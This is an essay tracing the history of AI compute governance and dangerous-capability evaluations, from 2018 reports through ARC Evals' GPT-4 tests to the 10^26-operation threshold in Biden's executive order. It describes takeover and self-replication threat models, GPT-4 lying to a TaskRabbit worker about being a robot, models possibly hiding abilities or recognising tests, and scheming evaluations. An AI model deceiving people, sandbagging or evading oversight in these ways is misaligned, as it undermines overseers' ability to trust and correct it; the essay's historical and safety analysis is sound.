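The argument for governing AI through its hardware appeared before the scaling laws. Tim Hwang, a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, set it out in March 2018 in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy software and data, but only a few companies make advanced chips, and chips have to be made somewhere and shipped. Hwang concluded that hardware was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to hide from regulation. He had in mind export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chipmakers and technical standards, and did not propose a reporting duty for large training runs.

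Hwang worried about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between the United States and China, so he made the hardware argument without the threat model of early theory. He also foresaw a later objection to compute thresholds, that hardware would matter less if new methods let machines learn from far fewer examples. Controls on chips could even hasten that change by giving researchers a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

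A month earlier, 26 researchers had suggested something close to Hwang's idea as part of a much broader report on crime and security. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its authors came from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, and they considered technology that existed already or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make it cheaper to write convincing fraudulent emails, to find weaknesses in software and to spread propaganda. The remedies came largely from computer security and from the control of other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Four of them reappear in some form after 2022:

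- Red teaming for safety problems as well as security flaws, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4.
- Risk assessment before publication. Researchers would ask what could go wrong if a capability became widely available, and then decide how much to release.
- Central access, in which customers use a model over the internet while the provider keeps the code and can cut off abusers.
- Monitoring of computing hardware, which the report compares with the monitoring of fissile material under nuclear agreements.

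These were mostly topics for study. On hardware, Brundage and colleagues asked how feasible it would be to monitor the world's computing resources, whether video game consoles should count, and whether publishing the results might encourage countries to race for the most computing power. They did not have a threshold or particular agency in mind. They also focused on where computers were, whereas Biden's order mainly concerned how much computation had been used to train a model.

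Later authorship gives some evidence of continuity. Brundage, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield all worked on the 2018 report, and all three co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Girish Sastry had helped extend OpenAI's data on training computation back to 1959. Amodei had worked in both areas even earlier, as a co-author of *AI and compute* and the Malicious Use report. He also guided the scaling-law project and later co-founded Anthropic. None of this proves that a particular official took an idea from a particular paper, but the people who measured computation and the people who thought about governing it were clearly in touch by 2018.

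### OpenAI's Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the document defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

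Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled this fear at FHI in 2013, though the Charter cites nobody. Like a responsible scaling policy, the promise commits a company in advance to change course if a stated condition is met. But the condition depends on a rival's prospects, which OpenAI would have to judge for itself, and the Charter has no test of OpenAI's own models and no list of safeguards. The Charter also said that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research in future, and this statement mattered sooner than the promise did.

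OpenAI acted on that expectation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It published a paper and a version of the model with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, gave misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as reasons for caution. These are all forms of misuse by people, and the announcement did not include an AI system escaping human control among its reasons.

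OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, its staff watched public forums for signs of planned misuse, and outside researchers studied the model's effects. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies on extremist writing and found that the copies could produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but this rate was too low to rely on without other evidence. Irene Solaiman, Brundage and their colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that there was some discussion of misuse on the forums but no direct evidence of actual misuse.

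Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention, and complained that outsiders couldn't check its claims. Hugh Zhang argued in *The Gradient* that people know photographs can be fake because Photoshop is everywhere, and that free access to GPT-2 would teach them the same about text. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which suggested that withholding a model would delay others only briefly.

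OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce the work, but it argued that a delay would limit how many groups could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss their norms. It called the decision an experiment. The lack of misuse doesn't settle the dispute, since it is consistent both with GPT-2 never having been dangerous and with the precautions having worked. The more lasting result was a procedure in which a company identified possible harms before release, made access depend on them, brought in outsiders to study the model, and published what it learned. The procedure had no fixed test that the model could fail, which is the main thing capability thresholds later added.

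In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI also recommended that governments systematically monitor the capabilities and social effects of AI, an idea that Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone developed in 2021. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers, partly so that it could respond to misuse.

The complaint that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims applied to every AI company. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published by Brundage, Avin and several dozen colleagues in April 2020, proposed ten ways to make claims about AI verifiable, including third-party audits, red teaming, rewards for people who report safety problems, and a shared record of accidents. The report also asked at least one laboratory to measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, and to consider whether others could do the same. This is much closer to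 a modern reporting rule than a survey of the world's hardware would be, but its purpose was still to make companies' statements checkable, and the report set no threshold at which anyone would have to report.

### Two research programmes at FHI

By then FHI had a second AI programme alongside Bostrom's, led by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University and a research associate at FHI. At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", meaning how countries could avoid a destabilising contest over powerful AI. In 2018 his group took the name Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* counted five full-time researchers and more than ten publications for the year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described the group as a recent addition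 to an institute that had long been thinking about superintelligence.

In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe set out what the new field should study. He distinguished AI safety, which deals with how to build AI systems, from governance, which deals with the institutions around them, including whether the people who build AI have the time, incentives and resources to do it well. He asked what a laboratory should do if it expects to reach superhuman ability in fields such as cyber operations within 6 to 24 months, and what governments should have arranged beforehand.

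Dafoe listed four routes to catastrophe. AI could entrench totalitarian government, provoke a war between great powers, or force everyone to give up what they value to stay competitive. The fourth was superhuman AI whose goals did not match human values, for which he cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay by Yudkowsky. He also used the 2013 model of an AI race to explain why competition would make that danger worse, and he thanked Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI for their help. These explicit credits show that early theory gave GovAI part of its threat model.

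Dafoe's research agenda included sections on measuring the inputs and capabilities of AI, and on standards and third-party verification. Both subjects reappear in the policies of 2023, but he treated them as areas for research and declined to say which work should come first. According to CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford, such work had to draw on the whole of social science and policy expertise. Arms control and the study of international institutions had more to offer this work than decision theory did.

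"FHI influence" can mean that a policy rests on Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, or that someone in Dafoe's group helped to devise it. The Malicious Use report is an example of the second without the first. Dafoe describes it as largely prepared by GovAI and FHI, but it left superhuman AI, accidents and races between developers outside its main scope, and cited work by Soares and Armstrong only to identify what it would not cover. Its proposals for red teaming and hardware monitoring do not depend on the arguments in *Superintelligence*.

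The two programmes overlapped. GovAI's list of publications for 2018 includes a paper on policy for superintelligent AI that Bostrom wrote with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, and GovAI was based at FHI and relied on it for much of its support. An FHI affiliation on a policy paper could mean either programme or both, so the paper's argument is a better guide to where its ideas came from than the affiliation is.

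## Tests for dangerous capabilities, 2022–2024

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no fixed test for dangerous capabilities. By the summer of 2022 Beth Barnes, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, was building one at ARC. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, advised her small team, ARC Evals. The team partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic and described its work as experimental.

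### How ARC Evals tested a model

ARC Evals based its tests on stories about how an AI system could take control from people. Barnes told the magazine *Asterisk* in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that her team looked for the easiest path to a takeover and picked out its hardest steps. The team turned those steps into tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server that runs a copy of the model.

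A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers had to connect it to a computer. ARC Evals described the procedure on an early web page:

1. The testers put the model in a loop. A program asks it for its next action, carries that action out and sends back the result, and then asks again. The model can run code on a remote server, control a browser and reason in writing before it acts. A prompt explains these tools and sets a task, such as installing an open-source language model.
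2. If an action is safe and legal, it goes ahead. If it could harm someone or would take too long, the testers simulate the result. When the model sends an email, for example, they divert it to a researcher, who replies according to the experiment's instructions.
3. The testers look for patterns in where the model gets stuck, make small changes to the prompt, and see whether it then succeeds.

The team wanted an upper bound on what a model could do, because other people would keep building better tools for it after its release. The testers therefore gave it help that an ordinary exam would not allow. Sometimes they had the model suggest several actions and chose the most promising one themselves. They also corrected particular kinds of mistake, such as invented facts, to find out whether the model would then succeed or had a deeper problem with its reasoning. Barnes called some of these measures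 hacks. Her team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of the task), so the testers corrected by hand the faults they expected fine-tuning to remove.

Under these conditions, a model's failure is fairly good evidence that it couldn't do the task alone, but its success is much weaker evidence that it could. Many people who heard about the GPT-4 test missed the second point.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

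OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4. ARC ran the model as part of a program on a rented server and gave the program a small amount of money and an account with a language model service. ARC wanted to test whether the program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. These would be copies only of the program that called GPT-4, because the model's parameters stayed on another server. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the tasks included tricking a particular person with a fraudulent email, hiding traces on the server, and hiring people online.

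GPT-4 could not do all this, but Barnes was impressed by how quickly it grasped how the programs and servers it was working in were set up, which she had found hard to explain to some people. It did worse at adapting what it knew. It could list the steps of an email fraud, but it tried to send the email before building the fake website the email linked to.

OpenAI described ARC's findings on GPT-4 as preliminary. ARC had not tested the final version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had tested that version or done its own fine-tuning, though OpenAI wrote that both would be needed to judge the risk reliably.

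The best-known part of the test involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC Evals later published a transcript showing that people had arranged much of this.

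ARC Evals told GPT-4 in a prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use a paid service called 2Captcha. Its task was to hire a human to open an account there. The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out GPT-4's commands to click and type, described each page to it in text, and interpreted unclear commands leniently.

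GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed passing the puzzle to a second instance of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 then asked the worker for help. After the worker solved one puzzle, the site presented a second, and the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The published part of the prompt did not tell it to lie, although the false name may have encouraged it to. The worker sent the second answer, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

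GPT-4 therefore never got into the account. The transcript is good evidence that it could produce a plausible lie when one was useful, but not that it could have hired someone without help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still presents the episode as sophisticated social engineering, though it mentions "heavy human scaffolding".

### Why the team chose autonomous replication

Barnes said her team focused on takeover risk. She argued that the damage from most technologies tends to be limited because a person has to decide when to use them, but that an AI system that sought power and could operate without a person would have no such limit. ARC Evals added that if harmful systems could also copy themselves and resist shutdown, it would be hard to put an upper bound on the damage.

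The team tested whether a model could keep itself running without human help. If it could not, people should be able to stop it. A company whose model failed the test would then have a simple case, which others could check, that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. ARC Evals called this a safety argument.

That argument worked only if the definition of replication was easy to meet. Kinniment and colleagues added that a system must improve itself and change its approach when a plan fails, but they did not require it to steal its own parameters from its developer, because someone else might steal them. Barnes also told *Asterisk* that her team ignored the possibility that people would notice the copies and shut them down.

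The replication test covers only one kind of danger. A model that couldn't rent a server might still help someone make a pathogen. Barnes replied that the two risks are linked, since the easiest path to takeover might involve persuading confused people to make biological weapons. That link is a reason to worry about a model that knows biology, but it doesn't show that a model is safe if it fails at replication.

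ARC Evals got its threat model from people close to the team. On its early page, it warned that superficial attempts to make AI systems safe could produce models that were "playing the training game". Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had used that phrase in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains a model on many kinds of computer work and rewards whatever human reviewers rate highly. Reviewers make mistakes, so a model that told them what they wanted to hear would sometimes score better than an honest one. A model that understood its situation could learn to seek high ratings by any means that worked, and it would have no reason to keep pleasing the reviewers once it could get what it wanted without them.

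Christiano had described a similar danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training might favour systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

Christiano and Cotra's threat model ends with Bostrom's treacherous turn, but they contributed the first part, an explanation of how ordinary machine learning could produce a system with a bad goal. Bostrom had imagined a system that already had such a goal, and his orthogonality thesis establishes only that such a system is possible. Christiano and Cotra's explanation also doesn't require a single system that rapidly rewrites its own code. Their threat model is best described as early theory adapted to trained models. Kinniment and colleagues thank Cotra, Nate Soares of MIRI and Carl Shulman, so they also had contact with the earlier theorists.

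The theory also affected the design of the test. Barnes pointed out that a future model might claim to love humanity only because that answer would get it released, which is one reason her team concentrated on whether a model could do harm. Another reason was that in 2023 a model's good intentions were too unreliable to count as a safeguard. But MIRI and FHI had not provided tasks to give a model or a way to run them, so ARC Evals had to work these out by trial and error.

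### Other developers take up the tests

In May 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, extended the approach to other dangers. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC, GovAI and several universities, and included Christiano and Allan Dafoe, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to test for:

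- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- planning political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- making long-term plans
- developing other AI systems
- situational awareness, including whether a model can tell that someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, which is close to ARC's autonomous replication but includes breaking out of the system that runs the model

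Shevlane and colleagues distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals itself. This rule lets developers act before they settle the harder question of how the model would behave. Developers could respond to worrying results by delaying training, training a smaller model or withholding release. Shevlane and colleagues also recommended testing weaker models first and repeating the tests during training.

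Shevlane and colleagues drew on early theory about power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, citing papers from 2016 onwards, including one co-written by FHI's Stuart Armstrong. To explain why tests were needed, they gave the examples of food, drugs, cars and airliners, whose safety rules already depend on methods for assessing new products.

ARC Evals published its first public report around the beginning of August 2023. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. This time the researchers didn't help agents that got stuck, and stepped in only when a model refused to take part. They thought that fine-tuning could make the same models much more capable, and that their results couldn't rule out the next generation of models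 being able to replicate themselves.

The report omitted transcripts and details of the agents, as Christiano noted in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the team's request. Shevlane and colleagues had given one reason for such caution: a technique for drawing out a dangerous ability could also help criminals. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test or judge how hard the testers tried.

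Google DeepMind followed in December with *Gemini* (2023), its report on a new family of models. The report cites Shevlane and colleagues for the idea of dangerous-capability tests and Kinniment and colleagues for the replication tasks. The models solved some beginner-level hacking challenges but struggled with longer ones. They sometimes deceived or influenced people in conversation, though the overall results were mixed. They did not come close to succeeding at most of the replication tasks.

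Mary Phuong, a co-author of the May paper, led a fuller account of these tests in 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Her team tested persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation, and models' ability to reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. They also tried to measure rare successes. If a model almost never completes a long task, a few failed attempts reveal little about its real chances. Phuong's team therefore divided tasks into milestones and tested each one separately. If a task has n milestones, the estimated chance of completing all of them is

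P(task) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing one milestone after the earlier ones are done. A model with a 50% chance at each of five milestones would finish about 3% of the time. Ten ordinary runs would probably show no successes at all, while testing the milestones would show that the model was some of the way there.

OpenAI adopted the tasks and ARC's term for them. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 0% on "autonomous replication and adaptation" tasks across 100 trials, though the model could complete some of the steps.

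### Security exercises, benchmarks and weapons control

Much of what these teams did was older than ARC Evals. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022, and other researchers had already used red teaming to reduce harmful output from language models. Google's hacking test was a "capture the flag" exercise, a familiar type of computer security contest in which players break into specially prepared systems to find hidden text.

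OpenAI's experts came from fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, chemistry, law and healthcare. They mostly examined problems unrelated to AI takeover, such as hate speech, social bias, propaganda, invented facts and loss of privacy, which critics of earlier language models had documented.

The tests for weapons knowledge drew on arms control. OpenAI borrowed NATO's definition of weapons proliferation and had testers ask GPT-4 about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it sometimes shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. Many of its answers were too vague or impractical to use, and longer ones contained more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to build such a weapon, because the builder would also need materials and laboratory equipment that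 are hard to get.

In another test, GPT-4 became more useful when a tester connected it to chemists' tools for searching the scientific literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the model found similar compounds for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. Someone with no interest in superintelligence could have designed this test, which revealed a weakness in the control of chemicals as well as an ability of the model.

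Machine learning had a testing tradition too. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, and by 2023 they had benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and offensive language. Barnes had done this kind of work herself, as one of the many researchers who wrote OpenAI's 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) records her view that benchmarks often lacked a specific purpose. Her team started with a threat, identified the activities it would involve, and from those developed tasks that the team could run. She also warned that a medical exam predicts a person's ability as a doctor much better than it predicts a model's.

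The results for GPT-4o support her point. Given 100 attempts at each of OpenAI's coding interview questions, the model answered 95% of them correctly at least once. But it finished none of the replication tasks and failed all ten attempts at engineering tasks from METR (formerly ARC Evals).

### Abilities that the tests might miss

The main weakness of capability testing is that testers may miss an ability the model has. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. A test in its first month would have underestimated what the same model could do.

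Barnes proposed giving the model more help in tests than it would have in real life, by correcting its mistakes and providing better tools. She also suggested giving auditors a fixed budget to improve a model before testing it. Companies would predict how much new tools might improve the model in the following months, and those that underestimated this would have to test more often.

The evidence is mixed on whether testing can establish the limits of a model's abilities. Before GPT-4's release, ARC Evals forecast how soon members of the public would get it to do things that the testers had thought impossible. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the number of such surprises had been at the low end of what the team expected, but she could not rule out that some untried technique would make GPT-4 far more capable. She would have been more reassured if there had been a set of key decisions, such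 as when to abandon a failing plan, that a model could not learn to make even after fine-tuning on examples. In most cases, though, a model given a reasonably large set of examples did about as well as people, so this method rarely established an upper limit on what a model could do.

A model might also hide an ability on purpose. More generous testing is less useful here, because the model would be working against the testers. In 2023 Barnes replied that some models could not understand their situation, or reason about what people knew, well enough to keep up such a deception. Google later relied on the same argument in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which cited the models' limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm from deception was low. An outside group also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developers had not given it.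 The group found it about as capable of this as other models, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

This reply has become harder to defend. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether records of conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Recognizing a test from a finished record is easier than using that knowledge during a test, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Google's, but testers can no longer assume that a leading model is unaware that it is being tested.

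A model's awareness of being tested matters mainly when it fails a dangerous-capability test, because a company would cite that failure to argue that the model is safe. In 2023 a failure by GPT-4 was persuasive largely because the model was clumsy, and that reason weakens as models improve.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The tests entered government policy before most of this research had appeared. On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented them as a first step towards fulfilling the companies' duty to ensure their products are safe before release. Tim Fist (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the seven included most of the companies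 with the expertise and computing power to build the most advanced systems.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models more powerful than any then available. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* (2023) lists the subjects the tests should cover: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; tool use and control of physical systems; models' capacity to copy themselves; and social harms such as bias and discrimination. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* lists the same subjects.

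Most of the list could have come from several places. Officials already worried about weapons and hacking, and researchers had studied bias in AI systems for years. ARC's work is the most likely source of the self-replication item, though the commitments name no sources and the record doesn't show who proposed it. Self-replication was an unusual thing to test a commercial product for, and ARC had tested GPT-4 for it only months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with ARC Evals, and Google DeepMind's researchers had put self-proliferation on their own list in May. ARC Evals published its full report only after the announcement, but the drafters could have read about the test in OpenAI's March report or heard about it from the companies.

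The commitments were much weaker than the tests that probably inspired them. Barnes wanted companies to pass a safety test before they built a much larger model, but the White House text applied to public releases. It required companies to give "significant attention" to each subject but named no result that would stop a release. Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments called for some outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the administration also announced work on an executive order, a more binding measure, at the same time.

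## Compute thresholds in the United States, 2023–2025

In July 2023, the White House was preparing an executive order that had to specify which AI models it covered. The companies' voluntary commitments applied to models more powerful than any then available, but included no measure of power. The order President Biden signed in October used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. A paper about "frontier AI" had suggested the same number three months earlier, and the order repeats some of the paper's wording.

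### Where the term "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a British science policy researcher, complained that the UK government had let the AI industry set the agenda for its safety summit at Bletchley Park. As evidence, he claimed that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched dictionaries, newspapers and academic databases for earlier uses of the term.

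People have long used "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering technology. The Oxford English Dictionary has an example from 1955 about guided missiles. Nerlich found that the phrase "frontier AI" began to appear around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* described China as a leader in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic article she found was a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese authors. In all these texts the phrase meant little more than new and promising.

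OpenAI didn't coin the phrase "frontier AI", though Stilgoe may have had in mind its newer sense, in which frontier AI is a source of danger. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote about "frontier AI models" in April 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues used the term in May for models that roughly matched or exceeded the best existing ones and differed from them in some important way. Neither definition included danger. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

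That paper has 24 authors, of whom four gave OpenAI as an affiliation and four gave GovAI, including both corresponding authors, Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek. Others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. OpenAI also published the paper on its website, and later that month it founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. So Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the term, but his complaint about the companies' influence has some support, because their employees helped write the definition and governments picked it up quickly. In September Britain announced that its Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its definition of frontier AI was almost word for word the one in a GovAI blog post from July.

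*Frontier AI Regulation* noted that its authors disagreed about the definition. Some preferred to call a model "frontier" if it exceeded existing capabilities, whether or not anyone had reason to think it dangerous, so that regulators would not have to judge the danger before they knew whether the rules applied. The paper conceded that its own definition was too imprecise for a law, so it went on to consider a count of operations.

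### Proposals for a threshold

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the year's best-known demand for a limit on AI training. In an open letter, it asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter didn't set a numerical threshold or explain how to measure power, but it did call for governments to track large pools of computing capacity.

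In the same month, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, considered how an inspector could enforce a limit in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, though the paper didn't set one. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. An inspector could then rerun parts of the recorded training to check that it had produced the snapshots. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, since a developer could otherwise train a model on chips that nobody inspected.

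Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, came closer. He suggested controlling exports of frontier AI models and said the simplest way to define them would be by training compute, for example as much as $1 billion could buy. He also wanted the government to track and license large computing clusters. His stated aim was to reduce existential risk from AI, and he presented the list as personal guesses. Muehlhauser had run MIRI until 2015, so he directly links early theory to the proposals for compute thresholds. But neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had suggested such a threshold in their work before 2015. Yudkowsky did call for a ceiling on training compute in *Time* on 29 March 2023, less than three weeks before Muehlhauser published his list. Muehlhauser could have taken the idea from that article or from the newer research on governing compute.

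Anderljung and colleagues explained why a regulator might want a compute threshold. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that copies can spread quickly. Regulators would therefore need to act early, and a developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules will cover a planned model. A definition based on the number of training operations makes this possible because developers can estimate that number in advance, whereas one based on test results requires a model to test. A developer who can pay for enough computation to cross the threshold can probably also pay to comply with the rules.

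The paper's Appendix A offers 10^26 operations as an example of such a threshold. It also uses that number as a line below which models could be exempt, so that academics and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them. A footnote estimates that this much computation would cost nearly $100 million or more. Anderljung and colleagues said they had no definite recommendation, and they did not derive the number from evidence about where danger begins. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put 10^26 at about five times GPT-4. A threshold there would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones, much as the open letter had asked.

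The appendix also discusses a threshold that would adjust itself. Regulators would identify the most capable models already shown to be safe, and examine only new models that developers expected to be more capable. This would take account of experience, but a new model might use less computation than a safe one and still be more dangerous because of a better algorithm or better data. To work out which differences mattered, regulators would need sensitive information that they might struggle to interpret.

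Versions of the proposal then reached the US government through ordinary consultations. GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a response to the White House science office, asked that developers report training runs above a threshold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) recommended that the government set thresholds for frontier models, track the data centres capable of producing them and require checks on customers who use large amounts of computation. Anderljung and Tim Fist, one of his co-authors, both had positions at CNAS.

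### What 10^26 operations amounts to

At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1 trillion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

operations, which is just short of the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it over.

Converting 10^26 into hardware and money requires some assumptions. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use. If it achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the training run needs

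10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A developer with 25,000 chips would need almost four months. With 30% efficiency and a price of $3 an hour, the cost doubles to about $280 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but they are of the same order as Anderljung's estimate.

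Biden's order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its capacity, the smallest such cluster could perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a reportable model, in 29 days. It isn't clear whether the drafters intended the two thresholds to be related in this way.

Journalists sometimes confused total operations with operations per second. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by KSL, gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the speed of the smallest reportable cluster.

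### The paper and the order compared

The order (Executive Office of the President, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) uses the term "dual-use foundation models" for the models it covers, not "frontier" models. But its examples of dangerous abilities closely resemble those in the July paper.

| Subject | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
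|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | Making it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons |
| Hacking | "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
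| Threshold | More than, for example, 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |

The phrase about control is the best evidence of borrowing. Most people would write "by means of deception" or "through deception", so two writers are unlikely to have independently written "through means of deception", let alone paired deception with obfuscation. In both documents the phrase ends a list that also includes weapons and hacking. The shared number would be weak evidence on its own, because 10^26 is an obvious round figure for a threshold slightly above GPT-4's training compute. Together, the wording and the number make it very likely that the drafters worked from the paper or from something else its authors had written. Both texts could have drawn on an earlier memo or consultation response, but that would probably have come from the same group of people.

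The drafters left out the paper's fourth example, persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, added radiological and nuclear weapons, and required a covered model to have at least tens of billions of parameters. The beginning of their definition, about models trained on broad data that generally use self-supervision, follows a 2021 Stanford University report on foundation models, which Anderljung and colleagues had quoted in a footnote. "Dual-use" is a standard export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

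The order's second threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, must have another source. *Frontier AI Regulation* left out specialised models, including those that predict how virulent a pathogen would be, arguing that more targeted rules would suit them better. On the same assumptions as before, 10^23 operations cost only about $140,000, so this threshold could apply to a university laboratory.

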